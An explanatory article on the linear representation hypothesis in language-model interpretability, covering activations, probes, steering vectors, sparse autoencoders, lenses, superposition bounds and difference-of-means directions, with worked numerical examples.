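# The linear representation hypothesis in language-model interpretability, and methods that describe activations in words

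## What are activations, directions and probes?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a language model encodes a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers rely on some version of the hypothesis whenever they fit a linear classifier to a model's internal numbers, or add a vector to them to change what the model writes. Since 2024, researchers have also used a second group of methods, in which a language model receives the internal numbers as input and describes them in words. Both groups of methods use the vectors that a model computes while it processes text.

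### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and gives each token a vector of 1,600 numbers. These vectors pass through 48 layers, and each layer returns a new vector of the same length at every token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

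An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so a ten-token sentence produces 480 activations in GPT-2, each with 1,600 numbers. Unlike a token's entry in the embedding table, its activation depends on the text before it. The token "bank" starts from the same vector in every sentence, but a few layers later its activation can differ depending on whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

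Two components in each layer do the work. The attention component consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that

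activation after layer *n* = token embedding + all attention and MLP outputs up to layer *n*.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In their vocabulary a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its output. Layer 30 can thus use what layer 5 added, provided that no layer in between has cancelled it. (Transformers also rescale the vector before each reading step, which complicates the algebra but does not change the picture much.)

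Because of this design, one could rotate every vector in the residual stream, rotate all the matrices that read from or write to it to match, and get exactly the same output. There is therefore no reason to expect the 700th number in a GPT-2 residual-stream vector to mean anything by itself. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and much early work tried to interpret them individually. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews a difficulty with this approach, which is that a single neuron often responds to several kinds of input that have nothing obvious in common.

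The stream also has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that use it. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream connects about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions on one side to the same number on the other. A feature is any property of the input or of the model's state that the activation may encode. If a model keeps more features than the stream has dimensions, each feature cannot have its own coordinate. Researchers therefore turned from single coordinates to directions.

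### Directions in numbers

Suppose a model had only three dimensions, and the activation at some token were h = (2, 1, 3). Suppose also that the direction for "French" were d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A direction is a vector of length 1, and d qualifies because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. To score the activation along the direction, take the dot product, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results:

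h · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.

Now add three times the direction to the activation. The new vector is h + 3d = (3.8, 3.4, 3), and its score is 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 5. The score has risen by exactly the 3 units of d that went in. Scores along other directions may change as well:

| Direction | Score of h | Score of h + 3d |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is d | 2 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1), at right angles to d | 3 | 3 |
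| (1, 0, 0), at an oblique angle to d | 2 | 3.8 |

Adding "French" does not affect a feature at right angles to it, but it shifts a feature along (1, 0, 0) by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 because the two directions overlap. In a real model with more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, so editing one feature can disturb others.

A subspace is the set of all vectors one can build by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. In the example, d and (0, 0, 1) span a plane, and the point in that plane nearest to h is (1.2, 1.6, 3). Some features need more than one number to describe them, so they correspond to a plane or larger subspace instead of a single direction.

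A linear map is multiplication by a matrix, and its output for a sum of vectors equals the sum of its outputs for each vector. For example, the matrix whose two rows are d and (0, 0, 1) sends h to (2, 3) and 3d to (3, 0). It sends h + 3d to (5, 3), the sum of those two outputs. Each row of the matrix computes a dot product with one direction. Every attention head and every MLP reads its input through a map of this kind, with far more rows. Any later layer can therefore read a feature that lies along a direction with a single multiplication, before applying any nonlinear function. This makes it convenient for a transformer to store features along directions, but it does not establish that trained models do so.

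### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a feature from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, such as French and English sentences, saves the activations at one layer, and fits the classifier to the labels. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activations with a learned direction, adds a constant, and applies a threshold. High accuracy on new examples means that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something else that correlates with the label. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that in fact detects how common a word is. As a check, researchers can fit a second probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about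 the activations.

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, as in the worked example, and checks whether the output shifts in the expected way. The researcher can also remove a feature by subtracting the direction multiplied by the activation's score on it: h − 2d = (0.8, −0.6, 3), which scores zero on d. Because both methods change the activation, a change in the output is evidence about cause, which a probe alone cannot provide. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also store the same information elsewhere.

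Probing and steering usually start with a concept the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns directions without being given any concepts. It learns several times more directions than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises reconstruction errors and, in the standard version, the total size of the weights in this sum, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers then work out what a direction stands for by reading the passages where its weight is highest.

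SAEs are now the standard tool for finding many directions at once, but they take a lot of storage and computing power. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, according to *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026). A more basic concern is that SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sums of directions, so they return a list of directions whether or not that is the best description. Barez and colleagues point out that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can learn substantially different lists, which makes it risky to treat any one list as the model's own set of concepts.

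The logit lens is the simplest way to get words out of an activation. It multiplies an activation from the middle of the model by the unembedding matrix, and the highest logits show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, testing it on GPT-2. Intermediate predictions were often rough versions of the final one. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers predicted "autoreceptor" and later layers predicted the correct word, "autoregressive".

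The logit lens works only to the extent that the middle layers share a coordinate system with the last one. The additive design of the residual stream encourages this but does not guarantee it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens yields no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens adds a learned linear map and constant for each layer, which translate that layer's activations into the last layer's format. This makes earlier layers readable, so they already contained the useful information in another format. But because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, it can skip intermediate steps that the logit lens would show. Both lenses give only a ranking of single tokens, and nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" to signal that activations probably contain other information that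 no such ranking would reveal.

### Where the idea of meaning as direction came from

The idea is older than the transformer. Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that pairs of words with the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. In the best-known example, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". If the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", then gender corresponds to a direction, and adding a vector in that direction can change a word's gender.

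The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual software excludes the three input words from the possible answers. When they removed this restriction, accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. In most of the failures, the program returned the second word of the analogy: man is to king as woman is to king. The arithmetic often moves the vector so little that "king" is still the nearest word, and the software returns "queen" only because it excludes "king". The evidence still supports the more modest claim that the offset tends to point in the right direction.

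*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation of why these analogies hold. In its model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently raises or lowers the chance that two words occur together. These independent effects multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition. Word vectors built from the logarithm of these co-occurrence statistics therefore contain a separate contribution from each attribute, and in the idealised model the analogies hold exactly. The model also explains an earlier finding that the analogies persist even after researchers delete from the text every pair of words that exemplifies them, such as "king" and "queen". They persist because each word's co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary also reflect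 the attribute.

Korchinski and colleagues describe these analogies as the natural precursor of linear structure in large language models. Liu and Han used a statistical method that predates SAEs to find interpretable directions in the token embeddings of three small open models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. These directions reflect how the vocabulary is organised. But token embeddings are the part of a language model most like the word vectors of 2013, because each token has the same embedding in every context. Activations in later layers have to represent whole passages, and may hold a passage's tone, a half-finished calculation or a plan for the next sentence. We can't conclude from "king" and "queen" that a model stores all of these in the same way.

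A tool that looks for directions can find only what the model stores along directions, and usually only the directions that someone thought to look for or managed to label. A tool that uses a language model to describe activations doesn't have this restriction and may find more. But a language model can describe almost anything fluently, and it may invent some of what it reports, or guess the original text from the activation and answer from that guess. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how strong the case is that models store something important that isn't along any direction.

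## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis" in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers with the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Papers use the term for at least five different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

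| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Additivity | An activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, and the weights are the features' values |
| Linear accessibility | A dot product with some vector recovers each feature's value, at least approximately |
| Linear control | Adding some vector changes one feature, and the model's output with it, without changing other features |
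| One-dimensionality | Each feature needs only one direction, not a plane or a larger subspace |
| Universality | Every feature that the model uses fits the description |

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the hypothesis by additivity alone. Some other papers also require features to be one-dimensional, while others rely on accessibility or control without mentioning additivity.

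### One claim without another

Additivity and linear control can both hold where linear accessibility fails. Suppose an activation is a single number, h = z₁ + 2z₂, where the features z₁ and z₂ are each either off (0) or on (1). The activation is additive by construction, and it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Linear control holds for z₁ because adding 1 to h when z₁ is off turns it on without changing z₂. A threshold at 1.5 recovers z₂ correctly, but no threshold can recover z₁, which is on when h is 1 or 3 and off when h is 0 or 2. The value of h still determines z₁, and a lookup table with four entries would recover it every time.

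Suppose instead that the activation has two dimensions and stores a quantity x as (x, x²). The dot product with (1, 0) recovers x exactly, so x is linearly accessible. But x does not scale a fixed vector, because doubling x from 1 to 2 changes the activation from (1, 1) to (2, 4), not (2, 2). A researcher who tries to make the same change by adding (1, 0) gets (2, 1), which the model never produces by itself. Later layers may respond to that vector unpredictably, so an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a working steering vector.

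Attempts to control a model through a representation can also fail because later layers don't use the information. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model forms a representation, which probes test, from whether it uses that representation, which interventions test.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the information is stored nowhere else. The linear subspace hypothesis makes the further claim that all the information about a concept lies in one subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests this by erasing a subspace and measuring how much information remains. Erasure removed most of the information about whether a verb is singular or plural, and about some kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. That is a good result for an editing tool, but the hypothesis requires erasure to remove all of the information.

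### Reading a feature and writing it take different vectors

Even if additivity, accessibility and control all hold, a feature may not have one direction that serves every purpose. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which reads the feature back out. They illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". With numbers, the example could go as follows:

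| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| happy | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |

The two representation vectors overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. For a text with cat = 2 and happy = 1, the activation is 2 × (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The cat probe gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and the happy probe gives 1, both correct. The probes work because each probe vector is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector. Using the cat representation vector as the probe would give 2.6, which is too high because it includes 0.6 from "happy".

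The reverse mistake is to steer with a probe. Adding the probe (1, −0.75) to the activation raises "cat" by about 1.56 but also lowers "happy" by about 0.94, so it is the wrong vector to add even though it reads "cat" perfectly.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a general reason for the difference. Halving the unit used for the first coordinate of every activation doubles that coordinate's values. The first coordinate of a steering vector must then double to have the same effect, but the first coordinate of a probe must halve to give the same reading. Both are lists of *d* numbers, but they are different kinds of mathematical object because they respond to a change of units in opposite ways. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, a rule that multiplies two vectors to give a number and thereby fixes lengths and angles.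 The ordinary dot product is one of many possible inner products.

Researchers sometimes use a vector in one experiment and only its direction in another experiment of the same study. Yao and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues' work on a vector that controls whether a chat model refuses requests. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues add the vector at its full length. In another, they erase the part of the model's activations that lies along it, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions work, but they support slightly different claims about a "refusal direction".

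### Park, Choe and Veitch's formalisation

The best-known attempt to connect reading and writing is by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from three notions of linear representation:

- subspace: pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by vectors that point the same way;
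- measurement: a linear probe gives the probability that the concept is present;
- intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

Their theory covers the last layer, where the model turns an activation into a prediction. Write λ for the last-layer activation and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), so the log of the odds between two tokens is

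log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If the subspace notion holds, the difference on the right is a positive multiple of one vector, γ_W, for every pair that illustrates the concept W. The log-odds are then a positive multiple of λ · γ_W, which is a linear probe, so the subspace notion implies the measurement notion. This probe has an advantage over one fitted to labelled text. If the French text in the training data were mostly about men, a fitted probe for French might also respond to text about men, whereas a direction built from translation pairs would not.

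For intervention, Park and colleagues need to say which other concepts should stay fixed. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a word can't make both changes at once. A steering vector λ_W for the concept W must satisfy

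λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0 for every causally separable concept Z.

Adding a multiple of λ_W then raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". As in the cat and happy example, the added vector must be at right angles to the vectors used to read other concepts.

In principle one could find λ_W from pairs of prompts that change the model's predictions about one concept and nothing else, but such pairs are hard to write. Park and colleagues instead derive it from γ_W, using an inner product other than the ordinary dot product. The dot product between unembedding vectors has no special status, because one can multiply all of these vectors by an invertible matrix and compensate in the activations, which changes the angles between concepts but leaves every prediction the same. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product as one under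 which causally separable concepts are at right angles, and prove that it converts each concept's reading vector, γ_W, into its steering vector, λ_W.

To estimate this inner product, they assume that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption narrows the options to a family of inner products, from which they choose the simplest without claiming a principled reason. It gives

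λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, a table of how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translation between languages. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from all the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male-to-female direction did not. When they added the male-to-female steering vector after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. With a larger multiple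 of the vector, "king" dropped out of the top five.

They also reported that most causally separable concepts are nearly perpendicular under their inner product. This is the weakest part of the evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The objection does not affect the test with left-out pairs, because random vectors would not line up with one another.

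A more serious limitation is that the theory covers only the last layer. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address intermediate layers, where most researchers fit probes and add steering vectors. Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually show the clearest linear structure in those layers. The definition also needs pairs of opposites, and many concepts have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to concepts such as "is an animal".

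### Superposition and the cost of linear access

A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use such nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. It depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active in any given text. If most were active at once, the small overlaps between their directions would add up and obscure each feature's value.

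Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions this takes. They assume that there are *m* features, that at most *k* of them are nonzero in any text, and that each value lies between −1 and 1. They split the hypothesis into two properties, linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation equals Az, where z is the list of feature values and the columns of the matrix A are the features' representation vectors. Linear accessibility means that the dot product of the activation with a feature's probe vector gives the feature's value to within an error ε. Earlier researchers, including Elhage, Hume and colleagues, had often treated the second property as a consequence of the first.

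If the activation is a weighted sum but any method can be used to read it, d = O(k log(m/k)) dimensions are enough, where O means "at most some constant times". This result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that dates from around 2006. The compressed-sensing method finds the feature values that would produce the observed activation and whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable representation vectors, this recovers every value exactly. But it requires solving an optimisation problem, which takes much more computation than a neuron's dot product with its input.

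If the reading must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that

- d = O(k² log m) dimensions are enough, and
- d = Ω((k² / log k) log(m/k)) dimensions are necessary,

where Ω means "at least some constant times" and the constants depend on ε. The two bounds nearly match. Linear access therefore makes the required number of dimensions grow roughly with the square of the number of active features, whereas compressed sensing needs growth only slightly slower than proportional to *k*.

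The proof of the first bound assigns each feature a random vector whose coordinates are each +1/√d or −1/√d, and uses the same vector to write and read the feature. Each feature's reading is its true value plus interference, which is the sum of its overlaps with the other active features, weighted by their values. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, *k* active features cannot produce an error of ε. The chance that two random vectors overlap by more than ε/k shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. With 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions, this chance is small enough that some choice of vectors keeps every pair within the limit.

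For the second bound, Garg and colleagues look at the table of dot products between every probe vector and every representation vector, because showing that representation vectors overlap isn't enough. As the cat and happy example shows, overlapping vectors can still be readable. A feature's probe must respond to that feature, so the entries on the diagonal are close to 1. The table is the product of two matrices with only *d* dimensions between them, so its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most *d*. By a known theorem, a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If *d* is too small, then, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. It follows from Turán's theorem, a result in graph theory, that some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those responses have the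 same sign, so a text in which exactly *k* of these same-sign features are active pushes the probe's reading off by more than ε.

Suppose there are a million features, each either on or off, and we allow an error of up to 0.5, the limit for telling on from off. If ten features can be active at once, no two feature directions may overlap by more than 0.5/10 = 0.05, which corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees. The table shows the formulas' results for this case and for twice as many active features. The first two rows leave out constants that the theorems do not specify, so only their growth is meaningful.

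| Requirement | Formula | k = 10 | k = 20 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for nonlinear reading | k ln(m/k) | 115 | 216 | 1.9 times |
| Necessary for linear reading | k² ln(m/k) / ln k | 500 | 1,445 | 2.9 times |
| Enough for linear reading | 4k² ln(m) / ε² | 22,105 | 88,419 | 4 times |

The number of stored features matters far less. Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the last row, because the logarithm doubles. A layer can therefore store a number of features exponential in its number of dimensions and keep them all linearly accessible, provided that few are active together.

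These requirements are for the worst case. In the 1,600 dimensions of the largest GPT-2, the last formula guarantees correct readings of a million features only when at most two are active. The guarantee covers every possible combination, including those in which all the overlaps have the same sign. For a typical combination of random vectors, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the error is around √(k/d). With ten active features in 1,600 dimensions, the error is around 0.08, well within the limit. Real features do not occur in random combinations, so actual interference could be higher or lower.

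Garg and colleagues show that a neuron's nonlinear function does little to reduce the number of dimensions needed. For on/off features, adding a constant and applying any increasing function leaves the lower bound unchanged, because such a function can't separate cases that the dot product has put in the wrong order. Reading the features from fewer dimensions would take more than one layer of neurons. The result concerns which features the next layer could read, and it may not read them all, since a layer with a few thousand neurons can compute only a few thousand dot products, however many features the activation holds.

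Garg and colleagues construct cases in which every feature is linearly accessible even though its representation and probe vectors are almost perpendicular and the representation vectors of all the features point in almost the same direction. This can happen only if some of the vectors are long. When all of them have length close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly at right angles. The common picture of one direction per feature therefore requires an additional assumption about the vectors' lengths. The distinction between representation and probe vectors also matters for sparse autoencoders, which learn one set of vectors for reading features and another for writing them, and there is no more reason to call one set the "true" directions than the other.

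### Features with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Whether this contradicts the hypothesis depends on whether the hypothesis requires every feature to be one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues regard their features as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and as nonlinear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. In their version, an activation is still a sum of many sparse, nearly perpendicular features, but each term is a point in a small subspace instead of a multiple of one vector.

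Two directions are always enough to describe a plane, so they also need a test for when two directions make up one feature. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude might be independent, which would make them two features. A model that gave each breed of dog its own direction would have many features that never occur together. The two coordinates of a circle meet neither condition. Knowing one narrows the other to at most two values, so they are not independent, and both are nonzero for most days.

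Chris Olah takes a similar view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He writes that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-authored, conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim much more important and gives it two conditions: features must combine by addition, and a more intense feature must be a longer version of the same vector. A circle can meet both conditions if the angle represents the day and the distance from the centre represents the intensity. Each ray from the centre then has a fixed meaning, so a probe for "Tuesday" can still use one direction.

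Olah's condition on intensity is stricter than requiring a feature's vectors to lie in a subspace. The curve (x, x²) from the earlier example lies in a plane, but it violates the condition if x is the feature's intensity, because increasing x changes the vector's direction as well as its length. Olah suggests that most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but that a failure of addition or scaling would send the field "back to the drawing board". He also considers a third condition, that a linear function can approximately recover a feature's intensity, but doesn't decide whether to include it in the definition. The bounds that Garg and colleagues proved two years later are a reason to keep it separate, because meeting it can require many more dimensions than meeting the other conditions.

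### The strong form

Allowing subspaces makes the hypothesis more plausible but leaves open how much of a model it describes. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which some of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the weak form is well supported and the strong form is probably false.

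The difference matters for a proposed safety strategy in which researchers list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. The strategy depends on the strong form, since a dangerous property that isn't a feature in this sense would not be on the list. It also requires each direction to have a single meaning that a person can understand, which Smith treats as a separate assumption. A network could store everything along directions and still use many of them for internal bookkeeping, like a program's loop counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

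Smith's main argument against the strong form draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player may picture the board explicitly, but something must then choose a move from that picture. If it did so by consulting an explicit representation of the rules, something would have to apply those rules in turn. At some point the system must behave correctly without consulting a stored description. A network's knowledge of how knights move could likewise consist of many small computations that together produce legal moves, with no feature that represents the rule.

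DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, for example, may choose one move over another because a search through thousands of possible continuations gave that move a better average result. The program explicitly records its decision, but the reasons for it are spread across the whole search rather than contained in any single internal state. Smith applies the same reasoning to goals. Bacteria act in ways that promote their reproduction without representing that aim anywhere, so a model might also pursue a goal that no probe could find.

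The argument shows that a system can be competent without explicit representations, which weakens any case for the strong form that relies on competence alone. It does not show how much of a language model works this way. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights and offers AlphaZero only as proof that tacit computation is possible. In a later review of the post, Smith was more confident, writing that "is wrong" would have made a better title and that the field had moved away from the strong view. In the comments on the post, Smith said that direct evidence against the strong form would be a mechanism that clearly does something useful in the model but is hard to express in terms of directions.

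The weak form has the opposite problem of being almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that a defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some" the hypothesis covers. They propose stating the hypothesis for one case at a time, by naming the model, layer, feature and set of texts. To test formation, one sets an acceptable error and checks whether any linear readout stays within it on average. To test use, one specifies an intervention and checks whether the output changes as it should.

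Whether linear probes find a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The probes reached 99% accuracy when they classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 62–75% when they classified the same pieces as black or white. The lower accuracy alone might have suggested that the model stores the board nonlinearly.

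## How does a difference of means yield a direction?

The simplest way to find a direction for a feature is to average the activations of examples that have it, average the activations of examples that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. If activations are weighted sums of feature vectors and every other feature has the same average value in both sets, the other features cancel and the difference is a multiple of the feature's representation vector. The method estimates the vector for writing the feature into activations, though researchers often also use it to read the feature from them.

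### The procedure

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this method to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Their procedure amounts to five steps:

1. Write two contrasting sets of examples, such as true and false sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France".
2. Choose a layer and a token position.
3. Run the model on every example, save the activation at that layer and position, and average the activations of each set. Call the averages μ⁺ and μ⁻.
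4. Subtract to get δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.
5. To classify a new activation h, compute δ · h and compare it with a threshold, such as the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

For the second step, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One prompt asked whether Toronto is in Canada, and the other asked the same about Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the answer towards "TRUE". Copying had an effect at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They chose the full stop, at layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter model, because activations there seem to summarise the whole statement. Activations at the last word sometimes varied mainly with the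 word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

A cheaper alternative is to repeat the procedure at every layer and keep the layer that does best on held-out examples.

### A worked case

Suppose activations have two dimensions. Examples with the feature average (2, 1) and examples without it average (0, 0). Within each class, the coordinates follow independent normal distributions, with variance 1 for the first and 9 for the second.

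The difference of means is δ = (2, 1). The average score is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 for examples with the feature and 0 for the others. Within each class the scores have variance 2² × 1 + 1² × 9 = 13, so their standard deviation is 3.61. The class means are therefore 5 / 3.61 = 1.39 standard deviations apart, and a threshold at 2.5 classifies about 76% of examples correctly.

The second coordinate contributes 9 of the 13 units of variance but only 1 of the 5 units of separation. The covariance-corrected version gives it less weight by multiplying δ by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix within the classes. Here that means dividing each coordinate by its variance:

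Σ⁻¹δ = (2/1, 1/9) ≈ (2, 0.11).

The average scores are now 4.11 and 0, and the variance is also 4.11, so the standard deviation is 2.03. The separation rises to 2.03 standard deviations and the accuracy to about 84%. This method is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. No classifier is more accurate when both classes are equally common and follow bell curves with the same covariance.

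Logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and equal covariances, it finds the same direction as the corrected version. With limited data, the two can differ. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) contrasts logistic regression, as a statistical method, with two geometric methods: the difference of means and the support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. But when a boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights also converges to the widest margin. Perfect separation is common with language models, whose activations often have more dimensions than the researcher has examples. With so few examples, the corrected version is also harder to estimate than the plain difference, which requires only two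 averages. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries and has no inverse unless there are more than 4,096 examples.

Another method starts from pairs of examples, one with the feature and one without. It subtracts within each pair and takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they are largest in mean square. If the members of each pair differ only in the feature, every difference is (2, 1), and the component points along (2, 1). If the pairing is random, each difference also contains noise from both members, and the component turns towards the noisy axis. Standard principal component analysis makes this worse because it first subtracts the average difference, which is what the researcher wants to find. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher needs labels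 to tell which end means "true".

| Method | Direction | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | 1.39 | 76% |
| Covariance-corrected, or logistic regression with unlimited data | (2, 0.11) | 2.03 | 84% |
| First principal component, random pairs, average not subtracted | (0.15, 0.99) | 0.43 | 59% |

### Why the less accurate direction may be better for intervention

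Adding the plain difference, (2, 1), turns a typical example without the feature into a typical example with it, so the plain difference estimates a representation vector. The corrected direction is a probe vector. If a researcher adds it instead, scaled until the corrected probe gives the right reading, the activation changes by about (2.05, 0.11). The probe then indicates that the feature is present, but the second coordinate has moved by only 0.11 instead of 1. Any later layer that reads the feature partly from that coordinate will miss most of the change in it.

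Marks and Tegmark tested this on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. They added a direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and checked whether this changed the model's labels. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a true one, or the reverse. With directions from the city sentences, the difference of means scored 0.77 for false statements and 0.90 for true ones in the 13-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Most of the advantage disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the difference of means scored 0.58 and 0.89 and logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99.

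These results are harder to interpret because of one of their controls, a difference of means between probable and improbable endings of text that states no facts. As a probe for truth, it did worse than chance on some datasets, yet adding or subtracting it in the smaller model scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so a vector for "probable" may be enough to change the verdict, and an intervention can succeed even if the direction represents something other than what its label says.

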